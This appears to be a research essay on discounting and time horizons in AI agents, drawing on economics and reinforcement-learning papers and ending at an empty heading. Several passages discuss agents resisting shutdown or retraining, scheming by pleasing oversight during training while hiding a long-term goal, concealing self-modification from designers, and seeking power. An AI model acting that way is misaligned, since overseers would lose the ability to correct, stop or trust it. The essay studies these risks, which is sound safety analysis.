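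Agents that are patient in this sense can still grow quickly. Hanson noted that the models predict growth "as fast as possible", unlike the calm immortals of science fiction. A program that could double its numbers every month would not give up 100 copies now for 110 next month, because the 100 would have become 200 by then. It would look extremely impatient, but its choice would reflect the return it could earn on the 100 copies, not any pure time preference.

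Peter McCluskey objected that organisms have always been able to reproduce asexually, and that sex spread despite its disadvantages because it produces better adaptation. Hanson replied that sex had been the only good way to exchange information about how to build better organisms, but that AI systems could instead buy and sell designs for their components.

A more serious difficulty is that copies may not stay perfect. Hanson himself expected asexual beings to change during their lives, so that their grandchildren could be very different from them. When generations are short, even a moderate loss of resemblance raises the discount rate sharply. If r is one half and the population is not growing, the rate is 2.4% a year for human generations but 47% for model generations of 536 days.

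*Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences* (Hanson, 2003) cites a paper by Blume and Easley suggesting that selection would leave descendants who do not discount future consumption at all. This reasoning applies to agents that own wealth and can use it to grow. Today a developer runs more copies of a model when customers pay for them, so patience will spread among commercial models only if customers want it.

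### Risks that copies share

Copies protect an agent from accidents that affect each copy separately, but not from events that destroy every copy at once. Suppose an owner keeps five copies in different places, each with an independent 10% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces the lost ones every January. The chance of losing all five in one year is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy, the total risk is just over 1%, and adding more copies would not bring it below 1%.

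Many of the dangers to a commercial model affect all its copies at once. A developer that retires a model from its service retires every copy, and a flaw in one copy is present in all of them. OpenAI says it paused access to a model in 2026 because of unwanted behaviour during limited internal use, then strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access. Extra copies would not have protected the model from that decision, and the restored model was slightly different from the earlier one.

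Robson and Samuelson showed that natural selection also favours a higher discount rate when individuals share a risk than when each faces it independently. Suppose all copies of a program survive in good years, half survive in bad years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. Average losses are 25% a year. If each copy faced that risk independently, 56% would remain after two years, but only 50% remain after one good year and one bad year. The survivors must therefore multiply faster to keep their numbers steady, which makes an early copy more valuable relative to a late one. In a population of constant size, selection would favour a discount rate of about 35% a year, compared with 29% if the risks were independent.

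In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins explains the effect with a more extreme case, in which the population doubles every year unless disaster strikes. He argues that individuals should discount as if it will double, because only that scenario matters.

### Subjective time and calendar time

An AI agent may think much faster than a person, so it is unclear whether its discount rate "per year" should refer to calendar years or to subjective years, where a subjective year is the time it takes the agent to do as much thinking as a person does in a year. An agent that runs at 100 times human speed and discounts at 3% per subjective year discounts at 300% per calendar year. With continuous compounding, it would value a reward due in one calendar year at e^(−3), or about 5%, of its immediate value, while a person with the same 3% rate would value it at about 97%.

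An agent that experiences 100 subjective years per calendar year would save very little if it needed a return of 3% per subjective year. An investment that returns 5% per calendar year would earn it only 0.05% per subjective year. It would do better to borrow, probably from slower programs or from people.

Whether an agent should discount by calendar time or by its own subjective time depends on why it discounts. The risk of retirement depends on calendar time, because thinking faster does not bring the retirement date closer. At 100 times human speed, a service life of 536 days would contain about 147 subjective years, so by its own clock the agent would outlive any person. That would help it finish a long proof, but the wheat would still need ten calendar years. Other risks come from the thinking itself, such as software faults or goals that shift through learning. A fast agent faces these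 more often per calendar year, so it should discount for them by the amount of thinking it does.

Measuring pure time preference in subjective rather than calendar time has strange consequences. An agent could make itself patient by pausing until the reward arrived, since no subjective time would pass. Two copies of the same agent running at different speeds would also disagree about whether the same reward was worth waiting for. Subjective time would matter if a fast agent found waiting unpleasant, because a year would feel like a century, but software can be switched off while it waits. An agent acting for a human should usually use calendar time, because the human will experience the delay that way.

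### Why a long life is not enough

A hazard rate of zero would remove only the discounting that comes from risk. An agent that had learned from human choices to discount at 33% a year could keep doing so even if its developer promised to run it forever.

A long life gives an agent reason to wait only if it cares about something that will happen in the later years. Suppose an agent's only aim is to translate a contract by Friday. Even if its owner stored copies of it in ten data centres and guaranteed their power supply for a thousand years, it would have no reason to give up anything this week for a benefit next month. The wheat-breeding agent, by contrast, has good reason to choose the ten-year plan even if it expects to be switched off tonight, provided it wants the harvest and trusts its successor to continue the work.

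## How an agent's goals set its time preference

The wheat-breeding agent and the translator have the same discount rate but want different things. If an agent wants something at a particular time, or wants only a certain amount of it, that goal determines how much it will give up now for a later gain. Two agents with no pure time preference can therefore differ widely in how willing they are to wait.

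### Four goals without discounting

Suppose four agents each have $1,000, which they can spend now or invest at 1% a year after inflation. None of them discounts the future or expects to be switched off. A paperclip costs one cent to make, and heating a room costs $5 a year.

| Goal | What the agent does with the $1,000 | When it stops saving |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a report by Friday | Spends whatever improves the report | Friday at the latest |
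| Keep a room at 20 degrees | Invests $500 and pays for the heating from the interest | Once it has the $500 |
| Make as many paperclips as possible, at any time | Invests all of it | Never, while the money keeps growing |
| Have the most paperclips exist in the year 3000 | Invests all of it, then turns everything into paperclips | Shortly before 3000 |

The year-3000 agent looks very patient today. Its $1,000 would buy 100,000 paperclips now, but by 3000 the money will have grown about 16,000-fold, enough to buy 1.6 billion. Late in 2999, though, the agent will be as short-sighted as the report writer is on Thursday, and in 3001 it will have no use for money.

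The agent that wants paperclips at any time has no such date. It can make 100,000 now or 101,000 next year, and next year it will face the same choice with larger numbers, so it could keep waiting forever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simple example of this problem. An agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward is (k − 1)/k if it collects in period k. The reward is always slightly larger one period later, so an agent that lives forever and doesn't discount never collects it.

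In practice, the agent wouldn't wait forever to make paperclips. It might run short of steel or profitable investments, or face a risk of losing its savings. If its savings earned 1% a year but had a 2% yearly risk of being wiped out, it should start making paperclips at once.

### Goals that give little reason to accumulate

Many writers on AI safety expect agents with very different goals to seek the same things, such as money and continued operation, because these help with almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives some formal support for it in the case of money, energy and computing power. But how long an agent has a use for these resources depends on its goal.

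The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival helps this robot only until it has fetched the coffee. More generally, *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that if a goal takes some time to achieve, a shutdown before that time is up makes success less likely. The agent therefore has a reason to keep running until that time is up, but not afterwards. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an agent with a short time horizon should also be more willing to give power back once it has finished using it.

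A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully achieve with limited resources. Such a goal reliably limits accumulation only if the agent accepts some risk of failure. The thermostat agent's goal seems satiable, since $500 pays for the heating forever, but the boiler might break or fuel prices might rise, and another $500 would protect against some of that. Suppose each doubling of the agent's reserve halves the chance that the room ever gets cold. If the agent cared only about minimising this chance, it would never have enough. If it also cared about something else, or was content with a 99% chance of success, it would soon stop saving.

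An agent whose goals are about its own conduct may have no reason to accumulate resources. If it only wants its present answer to be honest, getting rich won't make that answer more honest. But if it wants to minimise the number of lies it tells over its lifetime, it has a reason to influence its own future, perhaps by buying protection against anyone who might retrain it to lie.

A goal about conduct also does little to limit accumulation when the agent has another goal that rewards accumulation. An honest fund manager still tries to make money. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, it will probably find some ways to make money that it considers honest but we would not.

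Most agents will probably have several goals, which makes general predictions harder. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that what helps with one of an agent's goals may not help with all of them together. For example, an agent may want to finish a report but also to obey its principal when told to stop. Staying switched on would help with the report, but we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how much weight it gives each goal. *The Veto Variable* reports a similar argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that randomly chosen desires would bias agents towards particular choices without guaranteeing any of them.

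### Why a patient agent may hurry

An agent with no time preference has no reason to delay for its own sake. Suppose it can use an opportunity now, for a benefit worth V, or invest for a year and use the opportunity then. If its investments return r, a share d of the opportunity disappears during the year, and its discount rate is ρ, waiting is worth

V × (1 + r)(1 − d)/(1 + ρ)

An agent that doesn't discount the future might want to save as many species as possible. Its money earns 5% a year, but 8% of the species it could save die out each year. Waiting a year would save only about 97% as many species as acting now (1.05 × 0.92), so it spends the money immediately. A trader who discounts at 20% a year might have an investment that returns 30% and won't disappear. Waiting a year is worth about 108% of taking the money now (1.3/1.2), so he waits. Someone who saw only these two choices would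 wrongly conclude that the trader discounts the future less than the agent does.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an extreme example of a reason to hurry. The expansion of the universe carries distant matter permanently out of reach, so an agent that wanted as many resources as possible would lose some with every nanosecond of delay. The year-3000 agent could have the same reason to hurry if it needed more material than was available nearby. It would gather the material as fast as it could and still wait centuries before making most of its paperclips.

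### Dates, delays and changes of plan

A goal tied to a date can produce any pattern of saving without making the agent change its mind. The economist Robert Strotz explains why in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), where he asks how much weight he should give to drinking champagne next 26 September. The date might matter because it is a certain number of months away, or because it is his birthday. The weight may change as the date approaches if it depends on the delay, but not if it depends on the birthday.

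Strotz's model allows for both. At time τ, the value of consuming an amount C at time t is

λ(t − τ) × u(C, t)

where λ is a discount for delay and u is the satisfaction the consumption brings on that date. The year-3000 agent has no discount for delay, so its λ is always 1. All of its apparent patience is in u, which is zero for paperclips that exist in any other year.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly when an agent will keep to its plans. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant α such that

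d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

In other words, the agent may scale all its weights up or down as time passes, but must keep their proportions the same. Strotz had already found that exponential discounting is the only kind that meets this condition if the weights depend only on delay. Any pattern meets it if the weights depend only on dates, including the year-3000 agent's abrupt one.

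Unlike a fixed deadline, a horizon that moves with the agent can make it put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that always cares about only the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It plans to wait one step for the 2/3. When that step comes, the 3/4 is within its horizon, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, so it never collects the reward.

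An agent that discounts exponentially, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, does much better. At the start, it values the first four rewards at 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so it plans to take the third and does. The agent that doesn't discount would get nothing here either, for the same reason as in Hutter's example. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead but rarely have serious problems, probably because few games reward waiting in this way.

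An agent can also grow more patient with age without abandoning its earlier plans. In one of Hutter's examples, a reward's weight falls roughly as 1/k², where k is the agent's age when the reward arrives. At any age, about half of the remaining weight then lies within a period as long as the agent has already lived. A one-year-old agent would plan mainly for the next year, and a fifty-year-old agent for the next fifty. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a time-scale in advance, and he thinks people may plan in a similar way.

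Lattimore and Hutter also discuss omitting the discount parameter, since the rewards themselves can express a preference for early or late results. This allows much more complicated preferences about time, but the designer loses a simple way to adjust how far ahead the agent looks.

### Whether an agent would change its own patience

An exponential discounter has no reason to make itself more patient, even if it can rewrite its own program. Suppose it discounts at 10% a year and can choose between $100 now and $105 in a year. A version of itself with a 2% rate would wait for the $105, which the agent now values at only about $95, so becoming that version would lose it almost $5. Making itself less patient would also be a mistake, because a version with a 20% rate would take $100 now over $115 in a year, which the agent now values at about $105.

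*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves more generally that an agent with a constant exponential discount factor will change neither its goals nor its discounting, as long as it modifies itself only for a definite improvement and the rest of the world can neither read nor alter its program. The condition about reading matters because other people may treat an agent differently if they know what it wants. A lender who could inspect the agent's code might offer a cheaper loan to a patient borrower, and the saving could outweigh the $5. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a similar exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it.

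A hyperbolic discounter has a reason to interfere with its future choices even if nobody is watching, because it can expect to abandon its plans. The agent in Miller and Yampolskiy's example values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its full value. On Monday it prefers 30 units on Wednesday (worth 10) to 16 units on Tuesday (worth 8), but on Tuesday it will take the 16.

Strotz describes two ways to deal with this. One is to use a commitment device, which he calls precommitment. For example, he chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money by taking it sooner. The other is consistent planning, in which the agent considers only plans that it will carry out.

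Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game between an agent's present and future selves. In their example, an agent can take 4 units now, or take 1 unit now and let its next self choose between 3 units at once and 1 unit followed by 3 more a step later. The present self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values the 4 units at 8 and the slowest plan at 9. But the next self gives the last two steps weights of 3 and 1, so it will take the 3 units at once, which the present self values at only 5. The present self should therefore take the 4 units. It would have waited if it had expected its next self to wait too, though an observer might call its choice impatient.

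Software may have a further option that people lack, which is to rewrite its preferences directly. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent replace its discount function with

D(t) = 1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the change. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1, the two rewards are worth 8 and 10 as before, and it waits for the 30.

The new function also makes the agent steadily more patient. On the day of the change, a one-day delay halves the value of an immediate reward. A hundred days later, the same delay reduces the value by only about 1%. This is because the agent in effect keeps the weights it gave each date on the day of the change, when it cared very little about the difference between the hundredth day and the hundred-and-first. A very impatient hyperbolic agent could therefore become patient just by keeping its present preferences, while an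 equally impatient exponential agent would stay just as impatient.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not make this change. Its designers may have prevented it from altering its goals, or it may want to hide from them that it can. It may also have other ways to bind its later self, such as making that self less intelligent or withholding information from it, so that following the earlier plan becomes the safest choice. They acknowledge the danger that a less intelligent successor may make poor decisions. Strotz thinks people rarely precommit because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have. An agent that expects to learn a lot has the same reason to keep its options open.

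We don't know how often this problem would arise. Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably, they would "almost certainly" be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This argument isn't strong, because the number of possible discount functions is little evidence of which ones training would produce. It also assumes that the agent discounts by delay. An agent that wants paperclips in the year 3000 doesn't, so it has no inconsistency to repair.

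### Whether capable agents tend towards long-term goals

Researchers disagree about whether highly capable agents would usually have long-term goals. The best argument that they would is that a time limit is an extra condition an agent has to learn. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests that training may favour the simpler goal. Its example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that then also followed instructions in French. A goal that carries over to a new language might also carry over to longer periods. *Scheming AIs* (2023) similarly argues that goals have no time limit by default and that making a model indifferent to later consequences takes additional work.

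Customers have long-term projects and will probably want agents that can run a factory or carry out years of research. Training agents on such tasks could give them long-term goals even if simplicity did not.

Another argument is that any capable agent has to think about the long term, whatever its goals. An agent that needs a bridge for one afternoon still has to understand why bridges stand for decades. If training produces skill at long-term planning together with concern for long-term results, it may be hard to get an agent that has only the skill.

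The best argument on the other side is that an agent can understand the future without caring about it. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, including having as many paperclips as possible by tonight. An agent with this goal could know exactly how to have a trillion paperclips in a century and still have no reason to try. Greater intelligence would not lead it to adopt a longer-term goal either, because it would judge the change by how many paperclips it would have tonight, and the new goal would leave it with fewer.

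There is also doubt about how much long-term planning would achieve. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman reject the idea that AI would take over by playing "3-dimensional chess". If distant events are too hard to predict, an agent with a long-term goal will often act much like one with a short-term goal. Their actions would still differ when waiting brings a predictable gain, as with compound interest.

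Much of this disagreement arises because the arguments address different questions. According to the orthogonality thesis, a capable agent could have only near-term goals, and Hibbard's result suggests that such an agent would keep them. Neither shows that training is likely to produce such an agent. The argument from simplicity does address what training is likely to produce, but its evidence is indirect, because following instructions in French is very different from caring about the next century. Developers could also design training to penalise goals that reach too far ahead.

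The argument from simplicity also doesn't show that an agent would save indefinitely. A goal with no deadline has that effect only if the agent can never finish, or never be sure that it has. *Scheming AIs* gives "solve the math problem I've been given" as an example of a natural goal with no time limit. An agent with this goal might spend years on a hard problem and gather computing power to help, but it would finish an easy one in a minute.

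## What reinforcement learning does to an agent's horizon

An agent's goals depend partly on the rewards it received in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a scoring process rates the results, and each update makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers determine how far into the future results count by setting the discount factor (γ) and deciding where an episode ends. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the training process adds up reward before it updates the model.

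### The discount factor and the effective horizon

The agent acts in steps and may receive a reward after each one. It learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, each weighted by its distance:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward that follows the present action. This is exponential discounting, with γ in the place of e^(−ρ). At γ = 0.99, every further step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value.

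If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, because the endless stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) compares values of γ that roughly double this horizon each time, from 2 steps at 0.5 to 16 at 0.938 and about 500 at 0.998.

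Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry some weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for only about 0.004% (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022, *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*). The agent would therefore prefer 1 unit of reward now to 20,000 units in 1,000 steps.

Some researchers instead define the effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share of the total weight (Leike, 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). At γ = 0.99, it takes 299 steps to cover all but 5% of the weight and 459 to cover all but 1%.

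We can't convert these numbers into minutes or years until we know how long a step lasts. The table shows what γ = 0.99 means for agents that act at different speeds.

| Time between actions | Effective horizon (100 steps) | When a reward counts for 0.00004 (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| One second | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| One hour | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| One day | Over 3 months | Nearly 3 years |

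An engineer who makes a robot act ten times as often but leaves γ unchanged shortens the robot's horizon to a tenth of what it was in clock time. If γ was 0.99, she would have to raise it to about 0.999 to keep the same horizon. An agent that acted every second would need a γ of about 0.9999999984 to value a reward one year away at 95% of an immediate one.

Samiei and colleagues use two examples to show how γ changes what an agent does. In the first, the agent can take 10 at once or reach a reward of 200 four steps later. The later reward is worth 200γ⁴, so the agent waits for it if γ is above about 0.47. In the second, the agent can take 10 at once or follow a path that yields nothing at first, then 50, then a loss of 50. That path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with a lower γ takes the 10 because it discounts the 50 too heavily,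 and one with a higher γ does so because it gives more weight to the later loss.

### Why engineers discount

One reason to discount rewards is mathematical. If an agent runs forever, a plan that earns 1 per step and one that earns 2 per step both have infinite total reward, so the agent can't use the totals to pick the better plan. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200. Leike introduces discounting to get around this "technical problem", rather than to claim that later rewards matter less.

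A task that is certain to end doesn't have this problem, but engineers usually discount there too, because it makes learning more stable. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to visit 15 zones as fast as it could, within 2,000 steps. In a harder version, each zone also had its own deadline, and missing one ended the attempt. The researchers cared only about the undiscounted total, but with a standard training algorithm, robots trained with a γ below 1 achieved higher undiscounted totals than those trained with γ = 1.

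Training an agent to neglect distant rewards helps it do better in the long run because it reduces the noise in the agent's reward estimates. During training, the agent must estimate how much reward will follow from its present position, and the total over 2,000 steps varies a lot from one attempt to the next. Discounting leaves out most of the distant reward, which removes most of this variation. When Li and colleagues ran the same partly trained robot 20 times from the same starting point, the variance of its undiscounted total reward rose drastically with the length of the run, but with γ = 0.99 it stayed fairly low.

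Discounting did hurt the robots' performance. Li and colleagues changed the algorithm so that it also estimated how uncertain each total was and learned more cautiously where the uncertainty was high. Training at γ = 1 then worked as well as discounted training or better, and it did significantly better on the task with deadlines. They also compared the γ = 0.99 robot with one trained without discounting and given extra help with the structure of the task. On the task with deadlines, the robot trained at 0.99 had learned to collect reward early, and it had a higher discounted total but a lower undiscounted one.

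The best γ also depends on the task. Samiei and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds and found that effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best for gathering 40 scattered items. For reaching one distant goal, the best horizons were between 32 and 512 steps. The environments were simple, but the results show why engineers tune γ.

A γ of 0.99 is therefore poor evidence of what a designer values. She may want the robot to give rewards at every step equal weight, and may use a discount only because training would otherwise fail. The robot may still learn to act as if the distant future hardly mattered, so its impatience can be a side effect of training.

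### Discounting in language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers apply reinforcement learning to language models. In the standard arrangement, a step is one token (a word or a piece of a word) and an episode is one complete response. The model usually gets a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. Nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1, which causes no mathematical trouble because every response has to end.

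With a discount factor γ of 1, a correct answer after 4,000 tokens earns as much reward as one after 40. With a lower γ, the reward for a correct answer of T tokens would shrink to γ^(T−1). At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 500 tokens would earn about 0.61 and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.37, so training would favor shorter answers. Yang and colleagues think lowering γ could be a simple way to control length, but few researchers have tried it.

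One group that has is Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four models on mathematics problems with the reward

R = γ^K × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting

where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy at γ < 1 | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens at γ < 1 |
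|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, school problems (GSM8K) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, school problems (GSM8K) | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder problems (MATH) | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

On the school problems, discounting shortened responses by 22% for Qwen and 13% for Llama, with almost no change in accuracy. Accuracy changed so little partly because of how the researchers chose γ. They tried several values, kept those that matched the accuracy of undiscounted training on the training problems, and reported the one with the shortest responses. Where it mattered, they also let the discounted models generate more responses in training, so that they learned from about as much text as the undiscounted models.

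Discounting reduced accuracy in several cases. Both models that Ayoub and colleagues tested did slightly worse on the olympiad problems. When they lowered γ further for a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, its responses kept getting shorter, but its accuracy sometimes fell. Discounting the whole response rather than only the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by half a point to one point, because the model sometimes left out formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

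Ayoub and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best strategy is the shortest of the most accurate ones. How close γ must be depends on the problem. Suppose a quick guess takes 100 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while a careful answer takes 400 tokens and is right 90% of the time. The careful answer has the higher discounted reward at γ = 0.9999 (about 0.86 against 0.79), but the guess does at γ = 0.999 (0.72 against 0.60), so training with the lower γ would teach the model to guess.

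This is impatience about thinking, and it doesn't necessarily extend to other decisions. Training a model to answer in 170 tokens doesn't directly teach it whether to take $100 now or $150 next year. It could have an indirect effect, because a model that thinks less may foresee less, and poor foresight can look like impatience. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they didn't test this.

Some methods called discounting don't change a model's incentives. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) reduces how much a model learns from tokens that follow uncertain passages, but leaves the reward for a correct answer the same at any length. Its results are also hard to rely on. Accuracy was within the margin of error of ordinary training, and the paper reports identical training variances for two models of different sizes under two of the three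 methods, which looks like a mistake.

### Where the episode ends

Setting γ to 1 removes discounting only within the episode. Suppose an agent manages a company's reserves and can either take a 2% gain this week or wait three months for a 10% gain. If its developer scores it every week, only the 2% gain can earn it any reward, because the 10% gain would arrive after the episode ends, whereas with yearly scoring the 10% gain earns more. The agent scored yearly would look more patient, even though neither version discounts.

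The end of an episode is not always obvious. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes the unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update to the model can depend on anything that happens after 1 July.

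Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If a model earns one reward for writing a program and another for finding mistakes in it, the writing and the checking are two episodes, even within one conversation. A single reward for the combined result of many conversations would make them one episode.

Developers can also lengthen an episode without meaning to. Suppose they score a model's advice today, correct the score next month once they know whether the advice was good, and train on the corrected score. Results that arrive during that month can then affect the model. *Scheming AIs* warns that the episode could extend further than they intend. If a model came to want a number in a database of past rewards never to be changed, it would have a reason to protect that database indefinitely.

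### Why a model might care only about the episode

Reinforcement learning could give an agent a short horizon because training discourages it from giving up reward within an episode for a benefit after the episode ends. Suppose a model collects gold coins in a simulated world for ten minutes at a time, at ten coins a minute. In one attempt, it spends the last minute building a mine that would produce thousands of coins the next day. It finishes with 90 coins instead of 100, so the next update makes it less likely to build mines. After enough updates, one would expect the model to wait for a larger reward within the ten minutes, but not to give up reward for a benefit after them.

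Such a model would pursue only reward on the current episode. *Scheming AIs* considers a case in which AI systems could not seize power for at least six months. A model with episodes shorter than that would have no reason to help with a plan that paid off so late. It might even report other systems that were planning to seize power, if reporting them earned it more reward. Some researchers therefore want to keep models short-sighted.

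Redwood Research describes a model with an even narrower concern, one that cares only about the return on its present action. Such a model could arise because simple forms of reinforcement learning make each action more or less likely according to the return that follows it. When there is one reward at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, so the model acts like one that cares about the whole episode. The two can act differently when rewards arrive at several points. The model would then give up an earlier reward for a later one only if the later reward also counted towards the return on its present action.

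A model trained on short episodes can still learn to make long-term plans. A developer who wants an agent to increase a company's profits over ten years can't wait ten years to score it, but she can ask experts to judge its decisions within minutes and reward those that look best for the ten years. The model might then learn to say whatever impresses the experts. But *Scheming AIs* points out that if the experts judge well enough, the highest-scoring approach may be to really aim for long-term profit.

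### How goals could reach past the episode

The coin example shows that training pushes against sacrifices within the episode, but not that it pushes against caring about what comes later. A model that wants as many coins as possible in ten minutes and a model that wants as many as possible over all time could both collect 100 coins in every attempt, for instance because they never find a way to build a mine. They would earn the same reward, and the difference between their goals wouldn't affect the updates.

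According to *Scheming AIs*, the longer-term goal could score better, because a goal without a time limit may be simpler and leave the model more capacity for collecting. A goal that scored slightly worse might also survive, because training doesn't remove every imperfection. Evolution, another selection process, has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, but some people do care about the world that far ahead. This shows that a selection process can produce concerns that reach beyond anything it selected for, though not that it usually does.

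A model that understood its own training could also hide a long horizon. If it wanted coins over all time and expected to leave the simulation one day, it might earn a perfect record in training by collecting coins until each episode ended, and build its mines only after training was over. This would be patient, because the model would give up a little progress toward its real goal now for much more later.

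*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by researchers who recently published a method for measuring whether models seek reward, describes a model of this kind, which reasons "I will please oversight now" so that it can accomplish something else later. The list leaves open whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align, but presents the case that it does as strongest for models that seek reward as a means to a later end.

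Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt that training would often produce such models. A model with a hidden long-term goal has to keep working out that reward serves that goal, and be ready to stop seeking reward when it doesn't. During training, seeking reward always serves the goal, so this extra reasoning never changes what the model does and may fade. A model that just wants reward can skip it. The argument is plausible but indirect, because it depends on how much the extra reasoning burdens a model and on whether training removes unused abilities.

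Some goals also extend past the episode without any elaborate plan. Redwood Research describes a model whose goal is to keep its influence over what the AI system does after deployment. Such a model would give up reward now if that made developers more likely to keep it. Developers could produce this kind of model by accident. If they discard every model they catch grabbing reward, the remaining models may include some that aren't inclined to grab it and some that have learned to wait.

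A model that cares only about the present episode might still respond to distant incentives if someone could later change that episode's reward. Redwood Research mentions the speculative possibility that models would expect future AI systems to seize power and reward those that had helped them. *Scheming AIs* discusses a similar idea, in which a model suspects it is already in a simulation run by such systems, but treats this as highly speculative. Both ideas require the model to have unusual beliefs about who will decide its reward. Later events seem more likely to matter for an ordinary reason, such as a developer routinely correcting scores a month afterward.

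### Long tasks and distant outcomes

Being able to complete a long task is different from caring about distant outcomes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes.

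These figures measure ability rather than patience. A model may repair a program that would take a person a day to fix, yet be indifferent to whether anyone uses it next week. If a model did 16 hours of human work in one hour and then received its reward, its episode would have lasted only one hour. A model that could manage only three-minute tasks might still care about the year 3000 but be unable to do much about it.

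Ability and concern could still grow together because of how developers train agents for long tasks. Suppose a project takes 100,000 tokens and the only reward comes at the end. At γ = 0.999 per token, that reward would be worth practically nothing at the start, so the developer has to set γ at or very near 1, or give rewards along the way. For the agent to learn from the whole project's outcome, she also has to make the episode as long as the project.

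Limiting an agent's horizon to the episode is less reassuring when episodes are long. *Scheming AIs* argues that the longer an episode lasts, the more a model that seeks only the reward on that episode can gain by acquiring resources or power before it ends. Redwood Research adds that this depends on how long the model believes its episode is. A model that expects a score as soon as it finishes a small piece of software has little time to do anything else first. But if it regards its whole deployment as one episode, it could have a reason to spend months gathering resources, even though it cares about nothing after its developer retires it.

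## Making AI agents short-sighted on purpose

Some AI safety researchers want to keep agents' horizons short because longer episodes can give an agent more reason to gather resources. An agent that cares little about next year has little reason to acquire money it could spend only then, or to make sure it is still switched on then.

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward at every step while it runs, and its owner is about to switch it off. With a discount factor of γ, the agent values all the later steps together at γ/(1 − γ). It would therefore give up at most 1 unit to stay on if γ is 0.5, 9 units if γ is 0.9 and 99 units if γ is 0.99. If disabling the switch required giving up 20 units immediately, only the agent with a γ of 0.99 would do it.

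Impatience might make an agent safer even if its goals were wrong. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) write in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that a high discount rate, for example, may encourage an agent to shut down even if its objective doesn't accurately reflect human values.

### The trade-off between patience and shutdown

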